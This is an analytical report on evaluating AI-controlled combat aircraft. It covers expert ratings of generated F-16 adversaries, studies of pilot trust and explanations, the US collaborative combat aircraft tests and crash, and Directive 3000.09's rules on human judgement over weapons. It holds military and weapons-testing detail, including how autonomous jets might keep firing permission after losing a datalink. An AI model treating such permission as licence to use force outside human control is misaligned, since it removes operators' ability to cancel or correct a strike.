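Toubman, working at Leiden University and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, wanted a program to generate computer-controlled enemies for Dutch F-16 pilots to fight in a simulator. Professionals had already written four enemy teams of four aircraft each. Their behaviour consisted of states, such as patrolling or approaching, and rules for moving between them. Toubman cut this behaviour into pieces and added variants, such as a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction. A learning program then chose among the pieces in 40 simulated engagements against a scripted team, and in 40 more after that team changed its starting formation. A win scored 1 and any other result scored 0, and pieces used in wins became more likely to be chosen again.

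An earlier version of the method produced aircraft that wavered between attacking one opponent and defending against another. Toubman thought this behaviour might be quite effective in automated simulations but rejected it because no human pilot would fly that way. That is a good reason to reject it in a training opponent, which is supposed to resemble a real enemy, but it would be a weak reason to reject it in an uncrewed combat aircraft.

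Sixteen serving F-16 pilots and one former pilot flew in groups of four against the enemy teams. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, then watched recordings of the fights and rated the enemy on nine points. Neither the pilots who flew nor the instructors knew which enemy teams a program had generated.

Four former instructor pilots had helped design the rating form. They wanted to tie each rating to specific, observable events, but they could not define events that would reliably show how well an enemy had performed over a whole fight. The form therefore asked how often the enemy did something, and left the instructors to decide what counted as an instance. Experts can apply a standard they cannot write down, but nobody can build that standard into a score or a safety monitor.

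### When two sets of ratings count as the same

An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference, and with only five judges it could easily miss one. Toubman used an equivalence test instead, which assumes that the two kinds of enemy differ and looks for evidence that they do not. If d is the true difference between the average ratings and δ is the largest difference that counts as negligible, the data must rule out both

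d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ

In practice, the 90 per cent confidence interval for d has to lie entirely between −δ and δ. For intelligent behaviour, the interval ran from −0.45 to 0.25 and the margin was 0.68, so the ratings counted as equivalent. These are the averages on the five-point scale:

| What the enemy did | Written by professionals | Generated | Margin δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made pilots change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.80 | Equivalent |
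| Made pilots change their rules for firing | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.94 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | Different |
| Threatened pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | Undecided |
| Reacted to pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | 0.59 | Equivalent |
| Reacted to the reach of pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.73 | Different |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | 0.70 | Equivalent |
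| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | Equivalent |
| Tested pilots' combat skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | 0.60 | Equivalent |

Toubman concluded that the generated enemies were valid for training "to a moderate extent". Where the ratings differed, the generated enemies showed the behaviour more often, which made them more challenging. The instructors agreed moderately well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect consistency.

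There is some reason to doubt the margins. Toubman had no earlier study showing how large a difference would matter in training, so Toubman calculated the margin from a formula, δ = 4.58s/√n, where s is the spread of the ratings and n is the average number of ratings for each kind of enemy. The margin widens as the ratings vary more, so inconsistent judges make it easier for two enemies to count as equivalent. If the ratings for threatening pilots as they fired had been 50 per cent more spread out, the same gap of 0.45 would have counted as equivalent. The test also treated about 50 ratings as independent, although they came from five people watching 16 recordings.

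Matching the professionals' work is also a modest standard. Instructors rated the intelligence of both kinds of enemy slightly below 3, which meant "sometimes" intelligent, and the form had no item on whether the enemy flew safely. A form for approving a combat aircraft would need such an item, weighted more heavily than the rest. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors graded two AI controllers against a curriculum for human trainees. Under that system, a single perceived safety error often lowers a grade severely, and most of the AI controllers' grades were unsatisfactory.

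Toubman's instructors had a fairly easy task because the program could only recombine pieces that professionals had written or slightly altered. Even so, one instructor found several of the generated manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to offer no direct tactical advantage. Toubman accepted the criticism and suggested filtering such manoeuvres out. But an instructor might react the same way to a useless manoeuvre and to a good one that no pilot had tried. Heron's head-on gun attack won the AlphaDogfight Trials, but it would fail any rating based on training rules. Experts judge learned behaviour most reliably when it resembles something they know, and discovered tactics are valuable partly because they may be unfamiliar.

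### Seven opponents and more than 70 scenarios

An expert's opinion also depends on which fights the expert sees. AFRL spent two years testing seven AI opponents for pilot training in a project called the "Not So Grand Challenge". Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* reports that the opponents flew more than 70 scenarios with different starting positions, weapons and fuel. The testers scored them on 11 measures, including kills, losses to friendly fire, fuel management and time spent within range of enemy weapons. Each opponent did well in some scenarios and badly in others.

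Aptima, the company that led the work, proposed an automated "librarian" that would pick the best opponent for each trainee and scenario. In training, where an instructor chooses the scenario, this makes good use of opponents with uneven skills. A combat aircraft cannot choose its scenario in the same way, because the enemy also influences it.

Uneven skill is also easy to miss. If an opponent flies badly in 10 of 70 scenarios, an instructor who watches recordings of ten chosen at random has a 19 per cent chance of seeing none of the bad ones. If it flies badly in only two, the chance rises to 73 per cent. The instructor could judge all ten recordings correctly and still approve an opponent with a serious weakness. This would be less likely if the recordings came from a search for failures, or if the instructor saw the opponent's worst fights as well as typical ones.

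### Measuring trust in flight

A separate team in DARPA's ACE programme studied whether pilots would trust a policy to fly a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* lists SoarTech as the leader of the first phase, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa. Test pilots flew in the university's two-seat L-29 jets, which DARPA reported had cockpit sensors to record the pilots' physical responses.

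In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), from Iowa and Collins, had nine pilots fly nine short combat scenarios in a real aircraft. An autonomous system controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and carried out a mission management task. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, their mental workload, how well they did the other task and when they disengaged the autonomy. They found that disengagements, checks on the autonomy and workload could all serve as real-time indicators of trust, and they validated these indicators with conventional questionnaires.

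This was a real advance on asking pilots about their trust after landing. But Highland and colleagues say that future work still has to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. A count of disengagements cannot settle this. Imagine two pilots who each take over in 10 of 100 fights, and a policy that is about to make a serious mistake in 10 of them:

| | Takes over when the policy is about to fail | Takes over when it is not |
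|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Pilot B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

The two pilots trust the policy equally by this measure, but only pilot A supervises it well. To tell the pilots apart, researchers need an independent record of when the policy was about to fail. The ACE team planned to compare trust with the autonomy's actual capabilities, and DARPA scheduled flights on the X-62A to calibrate that trust.

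Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and other tasks. ACE paid for part of the work. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. More trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little. The experiment used real combat manoeuvres in flight, but the autonomous agents were only "simulated to be in control", so it could not show how pilots would respond to a learned policy that surprised them.

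Even a pilot with perfectly calibrated trust in the autonomous system may correct its mistakes too late. In a nose-to-nose pass like the X-62A's, a pilot who looks at a map for a second has little chance of noticing a mistake, understanding it and taking over. At those speeds the aircraft has to enforce separation limits automatically, which leaves the pilot to supervise slower decisions, such as whether to start the fight.

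### Directing four aircraft at once

A pilot working with collaborative combat aircraft would supervise several policies from outside. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of AFRL and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four of these aircraft in a cockpit simulator. The pilots had to report errors and choose one aircraft to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one aircraft was unreliable.

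Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the others. Lyons and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind and concluded that the pilots could distinguish the reliable aircraft from the unreliable one. The conclusion is plausible, but 13 pilots is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent, and an equivalence test like Toubman's would have been a better way to support it. The pilots also knew that looking for errors was part of their job, and pilots who are busy fighting may not look as hard.

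The unreliable aircraft did increase the pilots' workload. Suppose each reliable aircraft needs 8 seconds of attention a minute, so that four take up 32 seconds. If one became unreliable and needed 30, the total would rise to 54, leaving the pilot 6 seconds a minute to fly and fight. The number of aircraft a pilot can direct therefore depends partly on how often they go wrong. Lyons's pilots always had four, so the experiment cannot show the most a pilot can direct. In a civilian search-and-rescue task with several drones, Hartzler and Scielzo found that heavier workload was associated with significantly poorer results.

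### Trusting advice after it goes bad

Pilots who have too little time to check a machine's recommendations may accept them anyway. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested this with 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each participant used an F-16 simulator to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed five possible targets per mission, some of them decoys, and gave each one a confidence score. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the sensor readings behind a score, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

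The recommendations were good throughout one mission, bad throughout another, started good and turned bad in a third, and started bad and improved in a fourth. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations started good and 2.37 in the two where they started bad. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored people's trust and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly affect it.

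If this is right, a policy could earn a pilot's trust in the easy opening of a mission and keep it when conditions become harder. However, the paper describes two of the missions differently in its design and its results. The design table lists one of the high-trust missions as having bad recommendations throughout, which would contradict the conclusion. The error is probably in the table, because participants in the high-trust missions followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly, which would be unlikely if every recommendation were wrong. Also, only two recommendations remained after the change from good to bad, so participants had little time to revise their opinion. The effect needs a longer test before it is used in cockpit design.

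A helpful autopilot can also leave people less aware of what is happening. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), participants flew simulated surveillance missions with different autopilots. With an autopilot that followed waypoints, 70.3 per cent passed a question about the current situation, compared with 44.4 per cent with one that helped avoid collisions. The aircraft suffered less damage with the second autopilot, but its users would have been less prepared to take over if it had failed.

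### Do explanations improve predictions?

Explanations might let a pilot anticipate what a policy will do without watching it constantly. One method divides a policy's expected score into parts. Suppose breaking off an attack is worth 1 point for position and 6 for survival, while pressing on is worth 5 for position and 1 for survival. The policy breaks off because that option scores 7 points rather than 6, and the parts show that the survival points made the difference. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* uses this method and reports that it identified the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) discusses explanation in fights between several aircraft.

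Such a breakdown can help an engineer notice that a policy gives too little weight to survival. But the numbers are the program's own estimates, and in an unfamiliar situation a wrong estimate looks no different from a right one. A pilot also needs to know what the aircraft will do next, which an engineer may not need to know.

The clearest test of this comes from outside air combat. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked 29 participants to predict the next move of an agent in a simple search-and-rescue game, first without an explanation and then with one. They produced the explanations by copying the agent's behaviour into a decision tree and having a language model put the relevant branch into words. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. At that rate, someone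 who was right 40 per cent of the time without an explanation would be right about 73 per cent of the time with one.

The same language model also wrote explanations from a plain record of the agent's situations and actions. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with the plain-record ones. Together, the two ratios suggest that people predicted worse with the plain-record explanations than with none. Yet when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they showed no significant preference. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much as the other or more. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it improves their predictions.

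Other experiments had similar results. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people judged an agent after it had learned from their feedback. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, but agents scored highest when people had seen examples chosen for a marked contrast. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), four of five participants who watched selected videos correctly guessed what triggered an agent's behaviour, against two of eight who used an interactive tool. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the videos about 9 per cent of the time. Users of the interactive tool still largely reported a positive experience, so their approval did not mean that it had helped them most.

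Questionnaires about confidence therefore cannot replace a prediction test. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) gave an average rating of 4.00 to the statement that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, but this does not show whether they could. Nobody appears to have published a test like Zhang's with fighter pilots and an air combat policy. Researchers could stop a recorded fight just before a decision and ask pilots what the aircraft will do and how sure they are, with and without an explanation. If the explanation raised their confidence from 60 to 80 per cent but they were still right only half the time, it would have made them worse supervisors. The recordings should include fights in which the policy failed, because that is when a supervisor has to act.

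Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work better for high-level choices than for detailed streams of commands. It may therefore be better suited to a policy that chooses between attacking and defending than to one that moves the stick and throttle many times a second.

### Flying against the policy

Pilots can also learn about a policy by fighting it. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected their trained policies to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people in a cockpit can fly with or against them. The researchers' own flight model can calculate how the policy's aircraft moves and send the result to VR-Forces, or VR-Forces can receive the policy's commands and do the calculation itself. The second option is a useful check for the simulation gap because it puts the policy in an aircraft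 model it did not train on. The researchers plan to collect feedback from real pilots but have not yet reported any.

*Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, by Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which a team led by Teng trained a neural network that won 93 per cent of its fights against a scripted opponent after 120 practice fights. Its win rate peaked at 40 per cent against pilots in training and stayed below 10 per cent against experienced pilots. The experiments with people were small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots can't fly enough fights to measure a rare failure, but unlike a script, they can notice a weakness in one fight and exploit it in the next.

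## The record of uncrewed combat aircraft now in test

The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets designed to fight beside its crewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. They are the first aircraft in its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme. Both have fired missiles, and an F-22 pilot has directed one of them in flight. The Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*). Many could carry the same software, so one software mistake could affect much of the fleet.

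In the names YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed, so the production versions are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. General Atomics calls its jet Vengeance, formerly Dark Merlin, and Anduril calls its jet Fury. According to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the programme's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said each aircraft costs a third as much as an F-35A, which works out at about $28 million.

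### An aircraft from one company and software from another

Each jet needs two kinds of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot and handles the basics of flying. The mission autonomy software turns a human operator's broad direction into specific manoeuvres, which the flight software carries out.

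The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. Ben Bradley, a retired F-16 pilot who works for the software supplier Shield AI, writes in *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) that the Air Force had never bought them separately before. A set of open standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the software and the aircraft exchange information. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the mission software.

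Both aircraft flew with autonomy software from outside suppliers in February 2026. General Atomics reported in *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* that Collins's Sidekick software controlled the YFQ-42A. An operator switched on Sidekick from a ground console and sent it commands for more than four hours. Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* that its Hivemind software flew the YFQ-44A and completed all its test points (Shield AI, 2026).

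The separation lets the Air Force replace poor mission software without replacing the jet. It also means software may move between aircraft that turn, climb and accelerate differently. Bradley says Hivemind has run on more than 20 types, including a helicopter. That is good evidence that it can connect to many aircraft, but connecting to an aircraft is easier than fighting well with it. Sun and Tan's F-16 policy could send commands to a simulated F-22, but it won no fights flying one.

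### From first flight to formation flying

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, 15 months after General Atomics won the contract, according to the company's *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA*. The YFQ-44A first flew later that year. By February 2026 it was carrying inert missiles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. It fired its first missile in July.

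Both types flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first time one did, in early October. An F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives", and its autonomy software carried them out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force aptly compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the play and leaves the other players to decide how to move. A pilot who orders an intercept likewise leaves the software to choose the route, the speed and how close the jet will pass to other aircraft.

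On 26 October, Hivemind flew two FQ-44As together over a test range in Nevada. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) calls this the first time two of these aircraft had performed coordinated air combat manoeuvres. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the manoeuvres as tactics for fighting beyond visual range. The account comes from the supplier, as *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) notes. Flying two jets together is a step beyond flying one, because each must allow for what the other will do. But it is still far from the ten-against-ten fights researchers have simulated, or even the four aircraft that Lyons's pilots supervised.

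The Air Force planned a harder test in an exercise called Emerald Flag. In September 2026, Trevithick reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that it would be the first large exercise for these jets and would test how they work with crewed aircraft. It would also test the autonomy software, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. Such exercises can be valuable because many people are acting at once, and some will do things the software's designers did not plan for. To learn much about safety, the Air Force would have to record how often operators corrected or overrode the jets, as well as whether the missions succeeded.

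The Air Force ordered both types into production in June 2026, before the first missile shot, the F-22 flight or the two-aircraft flight. Buying the software separately makes this less risky, since early jets can receive better software later, but it also meant that the Air Force approved the aircraft before anyone could test the software they will use in combat. More designs may follow. Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, reports that a rival jet had made its first flight by early October.

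### Who decided to fire

The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the company's Lattice software received a target track, then an operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

The target was digital, existing only as data supplied by the test team, so nobody had to distinguish an enemy aircraft from an airliner. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target". An AIM-120 can steer by position updates sent from an aircraft until its own radar finds the target, so it was probably following updates about the digital target. The shot tested the launch and at least some of the guidance, but it could not show whether the missile would have hit a manoeuvring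 aircraft.

Reports disagree about whether the missile was live. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as live, but *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson said it was inert. Both could be right if the missile had a working motor but no warhead.

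The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November over the Navy's China Lake range, also at a digital target. It was the first of the two types to fire from an internal weapons bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Rogoway, reporting on the shot, does not say who selected the target or gave the order to fire. The Air Force's general rule would require a human operator to authorise the shot.

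The Air Force stated that rule when it announced the July shot, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force): "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It said that only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, decides whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said the tests showed these jets can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

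These statements are compatible if the operator approves one attack and the software then carries out the steps, such as giving the missile its target data and releasing it. But White's phrase would also fit a jet whose pilot sets conditions in advance, such as an area and a type of target, and whose software fires when it finds something that meets them. A person makes a decision in both cases, but in the second that person might never see the target. Shushnar's account supports the first reading for the July shot but does not rule out the second for later versions.

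Radio jamming makes the difference more important. Bradley writes that Hivemind can carry on "where the datalink goes dark", which is a large part of its appeal because an enemy will try to jam the link. But an operator without a link cannot command the aircraft at all times. The jet could lock its weapons whenever it loses contact, which would keep a person in charge but let the enemy disarm it by jamming. Alternatively, it could keep any permission it already had. Suppose an operator approves an attack, the link fails, and the jet takes another 30 seconds to reach its firing position. At a closing speed of 500 metres per second, the jet and its target get 15 kilometres nearer in that time. If the operator learns during those 30 seconds that the target is friendly, they cannot cancel the shot. Neither the Air Force's announcement nor Bradley's essay explains what happens to a permission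 after the link fails.

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from similar aircraft before the United States did, and at real targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kızılelma launched two Turkish-made missiles, one of them at a target drone. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. These shots tested the whole chain from launch to hit more fully than firing at a digital target would, but they were no harder as tests of judgement, because people had already chosen the targets. Trevithick describes the missiles and targets in both tests but does not say who authorised the shots or whether either aircraft carried a learned policy.

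### The crash of 6 April

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The company said in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) that the aircraft was a total loss but nobody was hurt. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

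The company's president, David Alexander, gave more details to Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could make tight turns without overstressing the airframe. Alexander said the new autopilot had flown only about 43 times.

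Trimble identifies it as a non-linear inversion autopilot, a type that works backwards from the motion it is meant to produce. It uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements should produce that motion, so an error in the model becomes an error in the controls. For upward acceleration with the wings level, the calculation is roughly

L = m(a + g)

where L is the lift needed, m is the aircraft's mass, a is the acceleration wanted and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the software has the mass as 3,000 kilograms when it is really 3,300, and it needs an upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It will produce 35,400 newtons of lift, which accelerates the real aircraft upwards at only about 0.9. A 10 per cent error in the mass has removed more than half of the acceleration. (These numbers are invented, and the real error may have worked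 differently.) An autopilot can normally correct some of this as it measures the aircraft's actual motion, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to do it.

The crash is relevant to the idea of making a learned policy safe by surrounding it with conventional software that people trust. It is not evidence against learned policies themselves, because the mission software did not cause it. According to Trimble, the limits that stop a command from harming the YFQ-42A are programmed into this same autopilot. If a learned policy had commanded a dangerous turn, the autopilot would have used the wrong weight to limit it. Engineers can read conventional code, but they may not find an error in it before it causes harm.

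Forty-three flights were also too few to give much reassurance. Even if the first 42 had gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert is certainly better than losing jets in a war, and the review found the cause within weeks. But the programme's approach works best for obvious failures. A policy that follows a retreating enemy too far, or flies badly only when two opponents split up, may not cause a crash in a test, so someone has to look for such failures.

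### How much of the software is learned

It is unclear from what suppliers and officials have said about the CCA software whether the Air Force is buying jets that carry a trained policy or jets that carry fixed rules, which engineers wrote after studying simulated fights. These are two of the three routes from discovery to use, and the trained policy needs much stronger evidence.

| Software | Supplier | Public description of how it works |
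|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A autopilot | General Atomics | Calculates controls from a model of the aircraft |
| Sidekick | Collins Aerospace | Carries out commands from an operator |
| Hivemind | Shield AI | An "AI pilot" that makes tactical decisions in real time |
| Lattice | Anduril | Took in the target track for the July missile shot |

Hivemind is the most likely of these to contain trained policies. Shield AI's learned policies have flown the X-62A, so the company knows how to put a trained network in a real jet. It may not have done so for the YFQ-44A, whose work so far has included formation flying and following a pilot's directions, tasks for which engineers have long written conventional code. Bradley describes Hivemind as understanding a commander's intent and adapting to the enemy, but does not say which of its decisions come from a trained network. "Beyond-visual-range counter-air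 tactics" could equally describe a learned policy or plays that former fighter pilots wrote down for programmers.

In *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing*, General Atomics said the jet's "autonomy core has been trained" over more than five years of flight testing. A network probably did not learn from scratch in those flights, because an untrained policy would soon have crashed the aircraft. General Atomics may have trained a policy in a simulator and used the flights to correct it, as the X-62A teams did. Or it may have used "trained" loosely, to mean that engineers improved ordinary software after each flight.

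It is also hard to tell from official labels whether an aircraft uses learned behavior. According to Shield AI (2026), Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target drones off California in December 2025. In an account by the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), a Navy official described this as flying "a fully autonomous aircraft" beyond the remote operator's visual range. The Air Force calls the CCA, which carries software from the same family, "semi-autonomous". Both terms describe how much a person has to do during the flight. A fully autonomous aircraft in this sense may only follow a fixed list of waypoints, while an aircraft that needs a person's permission for every attack may still use a neural network to choose every turn.

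A supplier could answer the question without giving away its tactics by listing the decisions the software makes, such as choosing a route, keeping formation, evading a missile and recommending a shot, and marking which of them engineers can change by editing a rule and which they can change only by retraining. For each decision that requires retraining, a reviewer could then ask what the policy trained on and what stops it when it is wrong. This list would be more useful than a percentage of the code, because a network that decides every manoeuvre in a fight may need only a few hundred lines in a program of a million.

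Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a policy's training could help an enemy build an opponent to beat it. But the Air Force could give the full list to independent reviewers and publish only whether trained software has any part in choosing targets or recommending shots.

### Testing software that keeps changing

The Air Force has built up to its weapon tests in stages. It first flew inert missiles to check how the aircraft handled with them, then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands correctly, and then fired a missile. This order is sensible because each stage can reveal a fault before the next makes it more expensive. The 412th Test Wing's Air Dominance Combined Test Force refined the computer models needed to make the July shot safe, and White said the shot let the team check those models against real data. However, a single shot checks a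 model under only one set of conditions.

A second group, the Experimental Operations Unit, tests the aircraft from a user's point of view. Its airmen, who are neither engineers nor test pilots, flew several sorties with the YFQ-44A from Edwards in early April. Ordinary users often find problems that specialists have learned to work around. But these flights focused on deploying and maintaining the jet near an enemy, so they could not reveal much about its tactics.

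Updates will be the harder problem, because each retraining makes earlier test results a weaker guide to how the aircraft will behave, as it did on the X-62A. Still, fast updates would be a great advantage in a war, since an enemy who found a weakness could use it only until the next one. Bradley argues that a hardware upgrade takes years, while an upgrade to the autonomy software could take weeks.

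Two aircraft and three software suppliers make six possible pairings. If every supplier issued an update every eight weeks, there would be about 39 new pairings to test each year. Showing that each failed in fewer than about 1 per cent of engagements would take 300 engagements without a failure per pairing, or 11,700 a year. No test force could fly that many. The Air Force may well use fewer pairings and update them less often, but even one pairing updated every eight weeks would need almost 2,000 test engagements a year.

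Teams will have to do most of this testing in simulation. A team could keep a fixed library of simulated fights, including every one in which an earlier version failed, and run each update through all of them before it flies. It could then use its few test flights for the situations where the new version's choices differ most from the old one's. Because the interface between software and aircraft is standard, the same library can test all three suppliers' programs. The team would have to hide some of the fights from the suppliers.

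## Law, policy and the argument over human control

A software update can make a jet behave in ways that nobody had seen when officials approved it. Whether the jet then needs a new approval depends on national policy and international law. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. A revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January.

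### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon's software may still find and track targets, rank them and decide when to fire.

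If a pilot orders an uncrewed jet to attack one flight of four enemy fighters, the jet is semi-autonomous even if its policy flies the whole fight, chooses which of the four to shoot first and times each shot. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific group. If the pilot instead orders the jet to attack any fighter of a certain type inside a box on the map, it is autonomous, because a type of aircraft is not a specific group. General White's phrase about jets firing "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either order. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

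Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a colonel who had said in 2021 that a human must authorise every engagement. The correction concerned the 2012 version, but the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 version kept the phrase unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous. The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a CCA's weapons. This is stricter than the directive requires, so the Air Force could relax its promise without breaking the directive.

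A jet that selected its own targets would usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, or crewed or uncrewed vehicles under an operator's supervision. A CCA that could shoot down missiles aimed at itself, but otherwise attacked only what its operator selected, might therefore never need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

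It is hard to tell how well the review works. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The testing rules apply to both kinds of weapon. Test teams must use realistic conditions, including "adaptive adversaries", and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", such as what a learned policy might do in a situation nobody tried. But the directive doesn't set a passing standard. One team might run 300 random engagements, and another might train a new opponent solely to beat the policy. Both teams could say they had met the requirement, though the second test is much harder to pass.

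The directive also requires a weapon to finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator before continuing. If a jet loses its radio link after receiving permission to fire, it may not use that permission outside those limits, but the directive does not forbid a shot within them.

### Does a retrained policy need a new review?

After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened "critical safety features". Retraining counts as a change, but it leads to broader testing only if it creates a new "operating state" or alters how the system moves between states. That rule works for software with a fixed list of modes, such as patrol, intercept and return, but retraining a network can change what the jet does in every mode without changing the list.

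The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a system quickly to correct bad behaviour. They have to test each correction too.

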